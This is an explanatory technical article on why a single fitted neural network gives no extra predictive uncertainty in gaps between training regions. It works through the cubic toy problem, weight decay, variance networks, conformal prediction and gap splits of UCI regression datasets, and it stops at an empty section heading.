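# Why a single fitted neural network shows no added uncertainty between training regions, and how Bayesian methods address it

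## Regression, point estimates and predictive distributions

Regression means predicting a real number, such as tomorrow's temperature, from one or more inputs. A neural network does this with a flexible formula that depends on many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training usually produces one setting of the weights, a *point estimate*, which the user then treats as certainly correct when making predictions. This can give good predictions but poor error bars, because it ignores the many other settings that fit the training data about equally well but can give very different predictions where there are no data. Bayesian methods average over these settings instead of picking one.

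The contrast is clearest in a *gap*, a region of input space that has no training data but lies between regions that do. *In-between uncertainty* is predictive uncertainty that is larger in a gap than at the data on either side. A network with a single fitted setting of its weights and a constant noise level has no in-between uncertainty.

### A cubic with a hole in the middle

In *Benchmarking the Neural Linear Model for Regression*, Ober and Rasmussen (2019) use a one-dimensional problem that is easy to plot. They pick 100 training inputs at random from the two intervals [−4, −2] and [2, 4], leaving a gap between −2 and 2. Each input has the output $y = x^3 + \epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is Gaussian noise with variance 9 (standard deviation 3). They adapted the problem from *Probabilistic Backpropagation for Scalable Learning of Bayesian Neural Networks*, in which Hernández-Lobato and Adams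 (2015) spread 20 inputs over the whole of [−4, 4], without a gap.

What should a model predict at $x = 0$? The true curve passes through 0 there, but only someone who already knew it was a cubic could be sure of that. Consider the family

$$f_c(x) = x^3 + c\,\max(4 - x^2,\, 0).$$

Every member agrees with the cubic at every training input but equals $4c$ at $x = 0$. With $c = 5$, the curve rises to 20 in the middle of the gap, and more data from the two outer intervals would never rule this out. A sensible prediction at $x = 0$ is therefore near zero, since the curve has to get from about −8 to about 8, with an error bar clearly wider than the ±3 that noise alone accounts for. How much wider depends on how large a detour one thought plausible beforehand, because the data cannot determine it.

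Foong, Li and colleagues (2019) state in *'In-Between' Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks* that confidence should be high near clusters of observations and low elsewhere, both between separated clusters and far outside them.

### The network and its kinks

A network with weights $w$ maps an input $x$ to an output $f(x; w)$. Most networks in this literature consist of rectified linear units (ReLUs), which apply $r(a) = \max(a, 0)$. With a single input $x$, a ReLU in the first hidden layer computes $r(ux + b)$, which is zero on one side of $x = -b/u$ and a sloping straight line on the other. The corner at $x = -b/u$ is the unit's *kink*. A network with one hidden layer adds up many of these functions, so its output consists of connected straight segments and changes slope only at kinks.

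Three ReLUs are enough to make a detour like the one above. The combination

$$t(x) = r(x+2) - 2\,r(x) + r(x-2)$$

is a tent: zero everywhere outside the gap, with a peak of height 2 at $x = 0$. Adding $c\,t(x)$ to a network's output moves its prediction at $x = 0$ by $2c$ and leaves its fit to all 100 training points exactly as it was.

### Likelihood, prior, posterior, prediction

The standard probabilistic model treats each observed output as the network's output plus independent Gaussian noise with variance $\sigma^2$. The probability density of the training outputs given the weights, the *likelihood*, is then

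$$p(Y \mid X, w) = \prod_{n=1}^{N} \mathcal{N}\big(y_n;\, f(x_n; w),\, \sigma^2\big).$$

The *prior* describes which weights are plausible before any data arrive. The usual choice is an independent Gaussian on every weight, with mean zero and variance $\alpha$. Hernández-Lobato and Adams place further priors on the noise and on the spread of the weights, but the algebra is shorter with both fixed. Bayes' rule combines likelihood and prior into the *posterior*, the distribution over weights once the data $\mathcal{D}$ are in:

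$$p(w \mid \mathcal{D}) = \frac{p(Y \mid X, w)\, p(w)}{p(Y \mid X)}.$$

The denominator is the marginal likelihood, the probability of the training outputs with the weights integrated out. For a new input $x_*$, the *predictive distribution* averages the forecasts of all weight settings in proportion to their posterior density:

$$p(y_* \mid x_*, \mathcal{D}) = \int \mathcal{N}\big(y_*;\, f(x_*; w),\, \sigma^2\big)\; p(w \mid \mathcal{D})\, dw.$$

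In the cubic problem, changing the height of the tent does not change the likelihood, so only the prior limits how tall it can plausibly be. The integral therefore mixes networks that agree at the data but disagree at $x = 0$. It has no closed form for a neural network, which is why there are so many approximations to it. A point estimate $\hat w$ replaces the integral with one term, $\mathcal{N}(y_*; f(x_*; \hat w), \sigma^2)$.

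### Weight decay as a point estimate from the posterior

The most common point estimate already has a Bayesian reading. Take the negative logarithm of the posterior, then multiply by $2\sigma^2$, which does not move the minimum:

$$-\log p(w \mid \mathcal{D}) = \frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_n \big(y_n - f(x_n; w)\big)^2 + \frac{1}{2\alpha}\lVert w \rVert^2 + \text{const},$$

$$\hat w_{\text{MAP}} = \arg\min_w \; \sum_n \big(y_n - f(x_n; w)\big)^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{\alpha}\lVert w \rVert^2.$$

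This is squared-error training with a penalty on large weights, also called weight decay or $L_2$ regularisation. The minimiser is the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate, the weights with the highest posterior density, as the textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) also states. A tight prior (small $\alpha$) means a strong penalty. *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) points out that a flat prior removes the penalty and leaves maximum likelihood. It adds that MAP is not fully Bayesian because it is still a point estimate. MAP uses the prior to choose one setting of the weights and discards the rest of the posterior.

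Weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a fixed fraction at each step, matches the squared penalty under plain stochastic gradient descent. *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* (2017) proved that the two differ under adaptive optimisers such as Adam, which rescale the gradient for each weight. Training with AdamW, which uses weight decay instead of the penalty, therefore does not, strictly speaking, compute the MAP estimate above. Ober and Rasmussen put the penalty into the objective and then optimise with Adam, so their baseline does aim at the MAP estimate.

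### Noise and function uncertainty

The variance of the predictive distribution splits into two parts. By the law of total variance, and with constant noise,

$$\operatorname{Var}[y_* \mid x_*, \mathcal{D}] = \sigma^2 + \operatorname{Var}_{w \mid \mathcal{D}}\big[f(x_*; w)\big].$$

The term $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance, also called *aleatoric* uncertainty. It would remain even if the function were known exactly. The other term, called *function uncertainty* or *epistemic* uncertainty, is the variance of $f(x_*; w)$ across the posterior, which more data in the right place would reduce. If plausible networks in the cubic problem disagree at $x = 0$ with a standard deviation of 4, the total variance there is 9 + 16 = 25 and the error bar is ±5 instead of ±3.

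Since $\sigma^2$ is the same at every input, any change in the width of the error bar across inputs must come from function uncertainty, as *Functional Distribution Networks (FDN)* (2025) notes about its own experiments. If a model lets the noise vary with the input, the first term becomes the noise variance averaged over the posterior. Published plots differ in which terms they show. Ober and Rasmussen shade one standard deviation of the full predictive distribution, while Foong, Li and colleagues draw two standard deviations of $f$ alone, so their bands can shrink almost to nothing at the data.

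The split depends partly on the model. Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026), in *Uncertainty in Physics and AI*, give the example of a die roll, which is random in a coarse model and deterministic in one that includes enough microscopic detail. They also compared four methods on a toy regression problem and found similar error bars inside the training interval but visibly different ones outside it. Where data are missing, function uncertainty depends largely on the modelling assumptions.

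A *Gaussian process* makes those assumptions explicit by placing a distribution directly on functions, with no weights: the function's values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian, with covariances that a chosen kernel $k(x, x')$ supplies. With Gaussian noise its posterior is exact, and the function uncertainty at $x_*$ is

$$k(x_*, x_*) - k_*^\top (K + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} k_*,$$

where $K$ holds the kernel values among the training inputs and $k_*$ those between $x_*$ and the training inputs. The formula starts from the prior variance and subtracts what the data explain. With a kernel that fades with distance, the subtraction is smaller in the middle of a gap. Bayesian neural networks with suitably scaled priors turn into Gaussian processes as their layers grow wide, so researchers often use a Gaussian process as a reference for what exact averaging over weights would give.

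### Two scores and their blind spots

Researchers mostly grade these methods with two numbers, both computed on held-out data. Let $m_n$ and $s_n^2$ be the predictive mean and variance at the $n$-th of $N_*$ test inputs. The root mean squared error (RMSE) and the Gaussian test log likelihood are

$$\text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N_*}\sum_n (y_n - m_n)^2}, \qquad \text{TLL} = \frac{1}{N_*}\sum_n \left[-\tfrac12 \log(2\pi s_n^2) - \frac{(y_n - m_n)^2}{2 s_n^2}\right].$$

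RMSE does not involve $s_n$, so it cannot detect overconfidence. The log likelihood, in units called nats, does involve it: a narrow error bar raises the score when the prediction is close and lowers it steeply when the prediction is far off. Take two models that both predict 0 at $x = 0$, one with an error bar of ±3 and one with ±5, and average over the noise in the test output:

| True value of the function at 0 | RMSE (both models) | Log likelihood with ±3 | Log likelihood with ±5 |
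|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | −2.52 | −2.71 |
| 12 | 12.4 | −10.52 | −5.59 |

The wider error bar lowers the log likelihood by 0.19 nats if the guess was right and raises it by 4.93 nats if the function was really at 12. This asymmetry makes the log likelihood useful for finding dangerous overconfidence, but a model with an unjustifiably narrow error bar still scores higher whenever its guess happens to be good.

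Log densities are of little use for comparing results across datasets, because a density depends on the units of $y$. Hernández-Lobato and Adams report 3.73 nats on a ship propulsion dataset and −2.97 on a protein structure dataset. Their typical errors were about 0.006 and 4.7 respectively, which explains most of the difference.

The log likelihood depends on both the accuracy of the predictions and the quality of the uncertainty estimates, so an improvement can come from either. *How to Evaluate Uncertainty Estimates in Machine Learning for Regression?* (2021) illustrates this with the original paper on Monte Carlo dropout, a method that removes hidden units at random during prediction. Dropout matched or beat the log likelihood of the competing methods on all ten datasets, but it also had lower RMSE on nine of them, so one cannot tell from these scores whether its error bars were better.

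A high test log likelihood does not show that a method has approximated the posterior well. In *Are you using test log-likelihood correctly?*, Deshpande, Ghosh and colleagues (2022) fitted a straight line with constant noise to 100 points whose noise actually varied. The exact posterior gave a 95% interval for the slope of 0.63 to 1.07. When they inflated the spread of an approximate posterior, the test log likelihood rose, and the best-scoring version had an interval of −0.29 to 1.99, which includes zero. The extra width compensated for the wrong noise model. They found a smaller effect of the same kind even with a correct model and ten data points. Test log likelihood measures how close the predictions are to the process that generated the data, and the exact posterior's predictions are not necessarily the closest.

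A score only measures predictions at the test inputs. Ober and Rasmussen drew the 100 test points of the cubic problem from the same two intervals as the training points, so neither score measures the predictions at $x = 0$, and they judge the predictions in the gap by looking at the plotted curves. A numerical test needs held-out data from inside a gap, which Foong, Li and colleagues created for a set of real datasets.

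### Where gaps occur in practice

Measurements over space or time have gaps wherever there was no sensor or the sensor was off. Bayesian optimisation uses a model's predictions and uncertainty to choose the next trial of a process when each trial takes a lot of time or money, and it repeatedly needs predictions between settings already tried. If the model is overconfident there, the search can miss the best setting.

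Active learning, which uses a model's uncertainty to choose which points to label, also depends on uncertainty in the gaps. Hernández-Lobato and Adams show that, with constant noise, choosing the most informative point is equivalent to choosing the input with the highest predictive variance. In the cubic problem, this rule would choose a point in the gap if the model had enough in-between uncertainty, and one or two labels there would greatly reduce that uncertainty. If the model's variance is the same everywhere, the rule cannot rank one input above another.

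Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019), in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, used the ship-propulsion data to test how missing uncertainty between training regions affects the choice of points to label. They expect gaps to matter most with few inputs, since in high dimensions few points lie between others. This dataset has 14 inputs, but most of its variation runs along a single direction and the points fall into clusters. Starting from five labelled points, they added 50 more, each chosen where the model's predictive variance was highest. With a Gaussian process, the RMSE was 0.04, against 0.12 for points picked at random (on a scale where always predicting the average scores about 1). With mean-field variational inference, a popular approximation that treats every weight as independent, a network with one hidden layer reached 0.94, against 0.15 for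 random picks. It had selected no points from many of the clusters, including all those nearest the centre of the data.

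## Why a single fitted network has no extra uncertainty in a gap

A network with one fitted setting of its weights has the same error bar in a gap as at the data because the part of the variance that should grow there is missing. The argument has four steps:

1. A point estimate replaces the posterior over weights with one setting $\hat w$, and so with one function, $f(x; \hat w)$.
2. The variance of $f(x)$ is therefore zero at every input $x$.
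3. Only the noise variance remains in the predictive variance.
4. If the noise variance is a single constant $\sigma^2$, the error bar has the same width everywhere.

The first three steps are just the law of total variance with one term set to zero, so they hold for any network, however large or well trained. Averaging over the posterior would make the error bar wider by the factor

$$\sqrt{1 + \frac{\operatorname{Var}_{w \mid \mathcal{D}}[f(x; w)]}{\sigma^2}}.$$

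This factor is close to 1 where training data is plentiful. In the earlier example from the gap in the cubic problem, it is 5/3, which widens the error bar from ±3 to ±5. Someone who wants to keep the single network has to argue that careful training makes the missing term unimportant, or that something else can replace it.

### Weight decay, early stopping and validation data

Regularisation changes which function training produces, but it adds no spread around that function. A model with one unknown weight shows this. Let

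$$f(x) = \hat f(x) + c\,t(x),$$

where $t$ is the tent from the cubic problem, with height 2 at $x = 0$ and height zero at every training input. Suppose that $\hat f$ is known and that $c$ has a Gaussian prior with mean zero and standard deviation $\tau$. The data contain no information about $c$, so its posterior equals its prior, and the function uncertainty at $x = 0$ has standard deviation $2\tau$. Stronger weight decay corresponds to a smaller $\tau$.

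| Prior spread $\tau$ | MAP value of $c$ | MAP error bar at 0 | Error bar at 0 after averaging over $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | ±3 | ±3.01 |
| 2 | 0 | ±3 | ±5 |
| 10 | 0 | ±3 | ±20.2 |

The MAP estimate is the same in all three rows. The strength of the penalty expresses how large a detour one thought plausible, but the point estimate does not contain that information.

Early stopping ends training before the loss has reached its minimum. The gradient of the squared error with respect to $c$ is

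$$-2\sum_n \big(y_n - \hat f(x_n) - c\,t(x_n)\big)\,t(x_n) = 0,$$

because $t(x_n) = 0$ for every training point. Without weight decay, gradient descent therefore leaves $c$ at its starting value, whether training stops after ten steps or ten thousand. In a real network the kinks move and the units affect several regions at once, so the curve in the gap does change during training, but only as a side effect of fitting points elsewhere. Wherever training stops, the result is one curve.

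Choosing these settings on validation data doesn't help much, since validation points normally come from the same regions as the training data. Ober and Rasmussen tuned the penalty, two learning rates and the number of passes through the data for their MAP networks. For the cubic problem, they used half the training points for validation, all from the two outer intervals. Foong and colleagues held back a tenth of their training data and gave MAP a shorter range of training lengths than they gave the Laplace approximation, since they expected MAP to favour early stopping. Both teams' tuned MAP networks still failed badly on two of nine real datasets when the test points came from a gap.

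One could instead hold out the data in one region and tune on those points. This would give some evidence of how far the true function tends to depart from the fitted curve in a gap. But a model with one curve and one constant noise variance can use that evidence only by changing the curve or widening the error bar everywhere.

The physics paper *Extraction of DVCS amplitudes off the nucleon* (2026) also says that weight decay makes uncertainties too small where there are no data, because it pulls all parameters towards zero. The paper's solution is to train many copies of the network, with a penalty that pulls each copy towards its own anchor instead of towards zero. In the one-weight model, copy $i$ would end at its anchor value $c_i$, so the uncertainty in the gap would be the spread of the anchors across the copies.

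### A larger constant noise variance

If the error bar is too narrow in the gap, why not just make it wider? For a Gaussian model with a constant noise variance, maximum likelihood sets that variance to the mean squared error on the training points,

$$\hat\sigma^2 = \frac{1}{N}\sum_n \big(y_n - f(x_n; \hat w)\big)^2,$$

so a larger value has to come from outside the fit. Suppose the network is accurate at the data and someone multiplies the correct noise standard deviation by $k$. The expected log likelihood at the data then falls by

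$$\log k - \tfrac12\left(1 - \frac{1}{k^2}\right)$$

nats per point. Going from ±3 to ±5 costs only 0.19 nats, as in the earlier comparison of those two error bars. But the ±5 band, which should contain about 68% of outcomes, then contains about 90% of them at the data. Going from ±3 to ±20, roughly what the last row of the table calls for, costs 1.41 nats at every point, and the error bars near the data become nearly useless.

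If a fraction $q$ of future inputs fall in the gap, where the function uncertainty has variance $v$, the constant variance with the highest expected log likelihood is $\sigma^2 + qv$. With $\sigma^2 = 9$, $v = 400$ and a tenth of the inputs in the gap, the error bar is ±7 everywhere, which is more than twice the correct width at the data and about a third of the correct width in the gap. Averaging over an uncertain noise variance does not fix this if the function stays fixed, because it widens the error bar equally at every input.

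### Networks that output a mean and a variance

A better reply is that the noise variance need not be constant. Nix and Weigend proposed in 1994 that a network should have two outputs, a mean $\mu(x)$ and a variance $\sigma^2(x)$, trained together by minimising

$$L = \sum_{n=1}^{N}\left[\frac{(y_n - \mu(x_n))^2}{2\sigma^2(x_n)} + \tfrac12\log\sigma^2(x_n)\right].$$

At a training point with error $r$, the best variance is $r^2$, so the network can learn that some regions are noisier than others. The width of its error bar can then vary, and the fourth step of the argument no longer applies.

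However, the sum includes only training points, so it has no term for any input in the gap. Adding $a\,t(x)$ to the logarithm of the variance leaves $L$ unchanged for every value of $a$. With $a = 1$, an error bar of ±3 at $x = 0$ becomes ±8.2, and with $a = -1$ it becomes ±1.1. The variance in the gap depends on how the network extends the pattern it learned elsewhere. In the cubic problem, the noise variance is 9 on both sides, and nothing in training pushes the network towards a different value in the gap.

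The thesis *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (Miani, 2026) describes a network that maps points in a plane to small images of handwritten digits and outputs a mean and a variance for each pixel. Its variances were sensible at the training points, with more uncertainty along the edges of the digits. But the smallest total variance on the whole map was in a corner far from all the data. That corner is outside the data rather than in a gap, but the loss has no term for either place.

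*Deep Heteroskedastic Regression* (Jordahn, Harrison et al., 2026) explains why this problem is worse in regression than in classification. A smooth classifier has to pass through 50% probability between one class and the other, so it must be unsure somewhere. But a regression network's predicted mean can go from −8 to 8 while its predicted variance stays tiny throughout, because a smooth change in the mean doesn't force the variance to rise.

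#### Noise or ignorance?

The variance output is meant to represent noise, but in practice it also picks up errors in the mean. Yi and Bessa (2026), in *Cooperative Variance Estimation and Bayesian Neural Networks*, prove that, for a fixed fitted mean, the optimal variance at $x$ is

$$s^2(x) + b(x)^2,$$

where $s^2(x)$ is the true noise variance and $b(x)$ is the difference between the true function and the fitted mean. This suggests a stronger defence of variance networks: if the mean is wrong in some region, the variance output should grow there.

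The variance output can reflect the mean's error $b(x)$ where there are at least some data. *CLAPS* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) simulated two regions with the same noise, one with few training points and one with many. Intervals based on a variance output were 4.4 times as wide in the sparse region as in the dense one, and contained 90.2% of the sparse region's outcomes, against a target of 90%. Intervals of one fixed width contained 84.0%. Presumably the mean fitted the few sparse points badly and the variance output grew in response. A related experiment varied the share of the sparse region's training points that was kept, from 100% down to 1%. As the share fell, the intervals there widened relative to those in the dense region over most of that range, but they narrowed again at the most severe thinning. In an empty gap, $b(x)$ may be large, but there are no observations to reveal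 it.

Treating the extra width as noise also leads to bad decisions, because it suggests that more data at that input would not help. Yi and Bessa combine a variance network with a Bayesian neural network to report noise and function uncertainty separately. On shifted test data, both estimates rose, although only the function uncertainty should have.

#### Better training of the variance

Much recent work on variance networks tries to make them train properly. A flexible network can fit every training point exactly, including the noise, and the loss then keeps falling as the predicted variance shrinks towards zero. Yi and Bessa show that for a single data point the loss has no minimum at any finite values of the two outputs. Yang, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Energy Score-Guided Neural Gaussian Mixture Model for Predictive Uncertainty Quantification*, trace another problem, a "rich-get-richer"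 effect, to the gradient for the mean. This gradient contains the error divided by $\sigma^2(x)$, so points with a small predicted variance dominate training and noisy regions are neglected.

Yang and colleagues replace the single Gaussian with a weighted mixture of Gaussians and add a second term to the loss. Jordahn and colleagues train the mean first, freeze it, and then fit the variance on held-out data, where the errors have not shrunk to near zero. For one molecular energy in the QM9 chemistry dataset, this raised the test log likelihood from 2.93 nats with ordinary joint training to 3.46. Both methods address real problems where there are data, but neither fits the variance in the gaps. Yang and colleagues' loss is still an average over training points, and held-out data from the same distribution have the same gaps as the training data.

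Two image datasets allow a direct test. Gustafsson, Danelljan and Schön (2023), in *How Reliable is Your Regression Model's Uncertainty Under Real-World Distribution Shifts?*, created them by removing the middle of the output range from both the training and the validation data. In ChairAngle-Gap the task is to predict the angle of a chair between 0° and 90°, without training images between 30° and 60°. In Cells-Gap it is to count up to 200 cells, without training images that show between 50 and 150. The test images cover the full range. Yi and Bessa report these test log likelihoods for the original datasets and the gap versions:

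| Method | ChairAngle | ChairAngle-Gap | Cells | Cells-Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One variance network, reweighted loss | −0.50 | −17.46 | −2.60 | −5.21 |
| One variance network, "natural" parameters | −4.70 | −4.69 | −7.38 | −973.22 |
| Ensemble of variance networks | −0.32 | −5.86 | −2.45 | −3.89 |

The reweighted loss counters the rich-get-richer effect and works well when the training data has no gap. With a gap, its score on the chairs drops by 17 nats. The score of the ensemble, which adds disagreement between networks to the variance, drops by 5.5 nats. Some of each drop comes from worse predictions as well as worse error bars, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the variance.

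In the second row, the gap makes no difference to the score on the chairs because the network's error bar is far too wide everywhere. The network seems to have done little better than a model that ignores the image and always predicts 45° with a standard deviation of 26°, which would score about −4.68 on the original dataset. The excess width lowers the score by about 4.2 nats per image when there is no gap. On the cell counts, the same method failed in the opposite way.

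### Conformal intervals

Conformal prediction avoids the noise model altogether and builds its intervals from errors on held-out data. In the common version, *split conformal prediction*, one part of the data trains the network and another part, the calibration set, sets the width:

1. Compute the absolute error $|y_i - f(x_i; \hat w)|$ at each of the $n$ calibration points.
2. Let $q$ be the $k$-th smallest of these errors, with $k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$.
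3. For a new input $x$, predict the interval $f(x; \hat w) \pm q$.

This interval contains the new output with probability at least $1 - \alpha$, even if the network is poor and the noise is not Gaussian. The guarantee assumes only *exchangeability*, which means that every ordering of the calibration points and the new point is equally probable. The new error is then equally likely to have any rank among the $n + 1$ errors. With 99 calibration points and $\alpha = 0.1$, $q$ is the 90th smallest calibration error, and the new error is at most $q$ with probability at least 90/100.

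A test point from a gap breaks the assumption, because the calibration set contains no similar points. In the cubic problem, an accurate network's calibration errors are almost entirely noise, so a 90% interval is about ±4.9. If the network predicts 0 at $x = 0$ and the function's true value there is 12, that interval contains the output less than 1% of the time. If the true value instead varies around the prediction with a standard deviation of 4, coverage is about 68%.

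Even when exchangeability holds, the guarantee is *marginal*, meaning it applies to the average over all inputs, so excess coverage in one region can offset a shortfall in another. In Kim and colleagues' simulation, fixed-width intervals contained 89.9% of outcomes overall, almost exactly the target, but only 84.0% in the sparse region.

Gustafsson and colleagues tested ten methods, including conformal ones, on their image datasets. All were well calibrated without a shift between training and test data but became highly overconfident on many of the shifted datasets. Conformal methods for shifted data need information about the shift or must allow for the worst possible shift. *Wasserstein-regularized Conformal Prediction under General Distribution Shift* (2025) notes that worst-case methods produce excessively large prediction sets.

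#### Where the local width comes from

Conformal intervals can also vary in width. One divides each calibration error by a local scale $\sqrt{v(x)}$, finds the quantile $q$ of these ratios, and predicts $f(x; \hat w) \pm q\sqrt{v(x)}$. The same proof works for any positive $v$ fixed before calibration. Calibration sets the overall size of the intervals, and $v$ determines how they differ from one input to another. The intervals are wider in a gap only if $v$ is larger there, so we still need a way to make $v$ larger in gaps.

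Kim and colleagues use the sum of a learned noise variance and a Bayesian term,

$$v(x) = h^2(x) + \phi(x)^\top \Sigma\, \phi(x),$$

where $h^2(x)$ is the variance output, $\phi(x)$ holds the activations of the last hidden layer, and $\Sigma$ is an approximate posterior covariance of the output weights. On eight real datasets the Bayesian term made the intervals 1.3% narrower on average than the same intervals without it. It also improved by 1.1% a score that penalises both width and misses. In the fifth of test points with the least training data nearby, the score improved by 1.8% and coverage rose by half a percentage point. These are small gains, but the test points came from random splits, where one would not expect the term to matter much. Kim and colleagues also point out that a very unusual input can produce familiar activations, in which case the Bayesian term stays small.

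*Full conformal prediction* uses all the data for training. To test a candidate output $y$ at a new input $x$, it adds the pair $(x, y)$ to the training set, refits the model, and checks whether the error at the new point is unusually large. Where the training data barely constrain the function, the refitted curve bends towards almost any candidate. The error therefore stays small, few candidates fail the check, and the interval is wide there.

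Thousands of refits are too expensive for a neural network, so Tailor, Correia and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Full Conformal Prediction for Neural Network Regression with Gauss-Newton Influence*, train once and approximate the refits by treating the network as linear in its weights near $\hat w$. A refit then shrinks the error at the new point from $y - f(x; \hat w)$ to

$$\frac{y - f(x; \hat w)}{1 + h(x)}.$$

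The quantity $h(x)$, called *leverage*, measures how strongly a new label at $x$ would pull the fitted curve towards it. With a Gaussian prior, it equals the function variance of the linearised model divided by the noise variance, although its derivation does not require a posterior. The version that worked best in the experiments also rescales the errors by leverage, and its intervals grow roughly in proportion to $\sqrt{1 + h(x)}$, the same factor by which averaging over the posterior widens an error bar.

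In the one-weight model with $\tau = 2$, the leverage at $x = 0$ is 16/9, and the interval grows from ±4.9 to ±8.2. A Bayesian 90% interval, with a standard deviation of 5, has the same width. The coverage guarantee still doesn't apply to a point chosen from the gap, but the interval is correctly wider there because many curves fit the data. The interval is still centred on a point estimate, but its width comes from an approximation to all the other fits.

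Tailor and colleagues note that Bayesian intervals are often poorly calibrated when the model is wrong, while conformal coverage does not depend on the model being right. The two approaches can complement each other, because calibration can correct the overall scale of the intervals where there are data and a posterior variance can widen them where there are none.

### When a point estimate does no harm

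Leaving out function uncertainty makes little difference where the posterior of $f(x)$ is narrow compared with the noise. If the posterior standard deviation of $f(x)$ is a third of the noise standard deviation, an error bar based on the noise alone is only 5% too short.

Function variance is usually small near plenty of data. In a model where only the $M$ output weights are uncertain, its average over the $N$ training inputs is at most $\sigma^2 M/N$, where $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance. With 51 output weights and 5,100 training points, the average is at most 1% of the noise variance. Kim and colleagues prove a similar result for their intervals: as information about the features accumulates, the Bayesian term vanishes and the interval width approaches the width given by the variance output alone. If there are many training inputs and every future input resembles them, a single network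 with a well-fitted noise variance is often good enough.

A point estimate can also be harmless inside a gap, if the gap is narrow or there is good reason to rule out the function straying far within it. The row with $\tau = 0.1$ is such a case, and Foong and colleagues found MAP competitive with Bayesian methods even in the gaps on three of their nine real datasets. But one cannot tell from the fitted network whether this is the case, because all three rows of that table have the same curve, training error and validation score. Distinguishing them requires outside knowledge of how far the function could stray, or observations from inside the gap.

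## Testing for uncertainty in gaps on real regression data

Researchers can get observations from inside a gap by keeping a middle region of a complete dataset out of training. The usual benchmark for Bayesian regression consists of about ten small public datasets from the UCI repository, on subjects such as house prices, concrete strength and the heating needs of buildings. Researchers normally split each one into training and test data at random instead of holding out a middle region.

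### Why random splits miss the problem

A typical random split trains on 90% of the points and tests on the other 10%. When the points are sorted by any one input, the chance that both neighbors of a test point are also test points is only about 1%. Long stretches without training data almost never occur unless the full dataset has a gap, and that gap contains no test points either.

So how much does it cost a network to ignore function uncertainty on such a test? Let $r$ be the function variance at a test input divided by the noise variance. If the model's mean and noise variance are right, leaving out the function variance lowers the expected log likelihood by

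$$\tfrac12\big[r - \log(1 + r)\big]$$

nats. For small $r$ this is roughly $r^2/4$, which is tiny. The energy dataset describes 768 buildings, so a random split trains on about 690. In a network with 51 uncertain output weights, the average of $r$ over the training inputs is then at most 0.074, by the bound given earlier. Ignoring it costs 0.0013 nats. The standard error of a typical score on this dataset is about 0.05, so the loss is far too small to measure. A network with more uncertain weights would have a larger $r$, but the loss would have to grow about fortyfold before it even matched the standard error.

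Results on another task suggested that the UCI benchmark missed something. Foong and colleagues point out that mean-field variational inference often beat rival methods on the UCI datasets but did poorly on contextual bandits, where a program must repeatedly choose between actions with uncertain payoffs. Choosing well requires knowing which payoffs are still uncertain.

### The gap splits

Foong and colleagues therefore made new splits of the same datasets:

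1. Choose one input and sort all the data points by it.
2. Withhold the middle third as the test set.
3. Use the outer two thirds for training, with a tenth of them set aside to choose settings such as the learning rate. Then retrain on all of the outer points.
4. Repeat for each of the other inputs.

A dataset with $D$ inputs gives $D$ *gap splits*. Energy has eight inputs, so it has eight gap splits, and each withholds 256 consecutive buildings in the sorted order.

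In their view, a satisfactory method scores well on the standard splits, which shows that it can fit the data, and avoids catastrophically poor scores on the gap splits. They do not expect the two scores to be equal, because predictions in a gap should be less accurate and have wider error bars.

Their MAP networks had one or two hidden layers of 50 units and a constant noise variance, fitted by maximum likelihood. With one hidden layer of ReLUs, the average test log likelihoods (± one standard error) were:

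| Dataset | Standard splits | Gap splits |
|---|---|---|
| boston | −2.71 ± 0.10 | −2.88 ± 0.09 |
| concrete | −3.17 ± 0.04 | −3.62 ± 0.07 |
| energy | −1.02 ± 0.05 | −67.81 ± 39.06 |
| kin8nm | 1.09 ± 0.01 | 1.02 ± 0.03 |
| naval | 5.75 ± 0.05 | −885.51 ± 187.94 |
| power | −2.82 ± 0.01 | −2.84 ± 0.02 |
| protein | −2.92 ± 0.00 | −3.05 ± 0.02 |
| wine | −0.98 ± 0.02 | −0.98 ± 0.02 |
| yacht | −2.30 ± 0.02 | −2.37 ± 0.03 |

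Naval, the ship-propulsion dataset, has the best score of any dataset on the standard splits but by far the worst on the gap splits. The score on Energy also falls sharply. On the other seven datasets, the score drops by only 0.13 nats on average, and on wine it does not drop at all.

Changing the architecture doesn't help much. With smooth tanh units instead of ReLUs, the naval score improves to −260.25 ± 47.20, but the energy score worsens to −104.53 ± 61.60. With two hidden layers of ReLUs, the naval score is −742.49 ± 168.32 and the energy score is −37.51 ± 22.79.

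Most of the datasets barely react, perhaps partly because withholding the middle of one input doesn't always create much of a gap. Suppose 5,000 training points are spread evenly over an eight-dimensional cube with sides of length 1. A typical point's nearest neighbour is then about 0.3 away, even with nothing withheld. A point in the middle third along one input is at most 0.17 from the edge of the withheld region, so the split hardly changes how isolated it is. In the naval dataset, by contrast, most of the variation runs along a single direction, so withholding the middle of one input can also remove the middle of several others.

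### From a small error to hundreds of nats

A score of −885 looks absurd, but simple arithmetic gives a number of that size. When a Gaussian model has the right noise standard deviation $\sigma$ and its function uncertainty is negligible, its expected log likelihood is

$$-\log\sigma - \tfrac12\log(2\pi e) \approx -\log\sigma - 1.42.$$

Setting this equal to 5.75, naval's score on the standard splits, gives $\sigma \approx 0.00077$. The network is extremely accurate on these splits, and its error bar is correspondingly narrow.

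An error of $e$ in the prediction costs $e^2/(2\sigma^2)$ nats. The MAP networks that Ober and Rasmussen trained had an RMSE of 0.02 to 0.03 on naval's gap splits. Taking 0.03,

$$\frac{0.03^2}{2 \times 0.00077^2} \approx 760.$$

The error in the gap is about 39 times the width of the error bar, and the log likelihood penalty grows with the square of that ratio. The other terms of the log likelihood add back about 6 nats, so the predicted score is around −750, compared with −885.51 in the table.

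This is only an order-of-magnitude reconstruction. The error comes from a different team's networks and is rounded to two decimals, so it could be anywhere from 0.025 to 0.035, which gives a penalty of 530 to 1,030 nats. The value of $\sigma$ comes from the standard splits, whereas each network in the gap test fits its own $\sigma$.

### The same failure at different sizes

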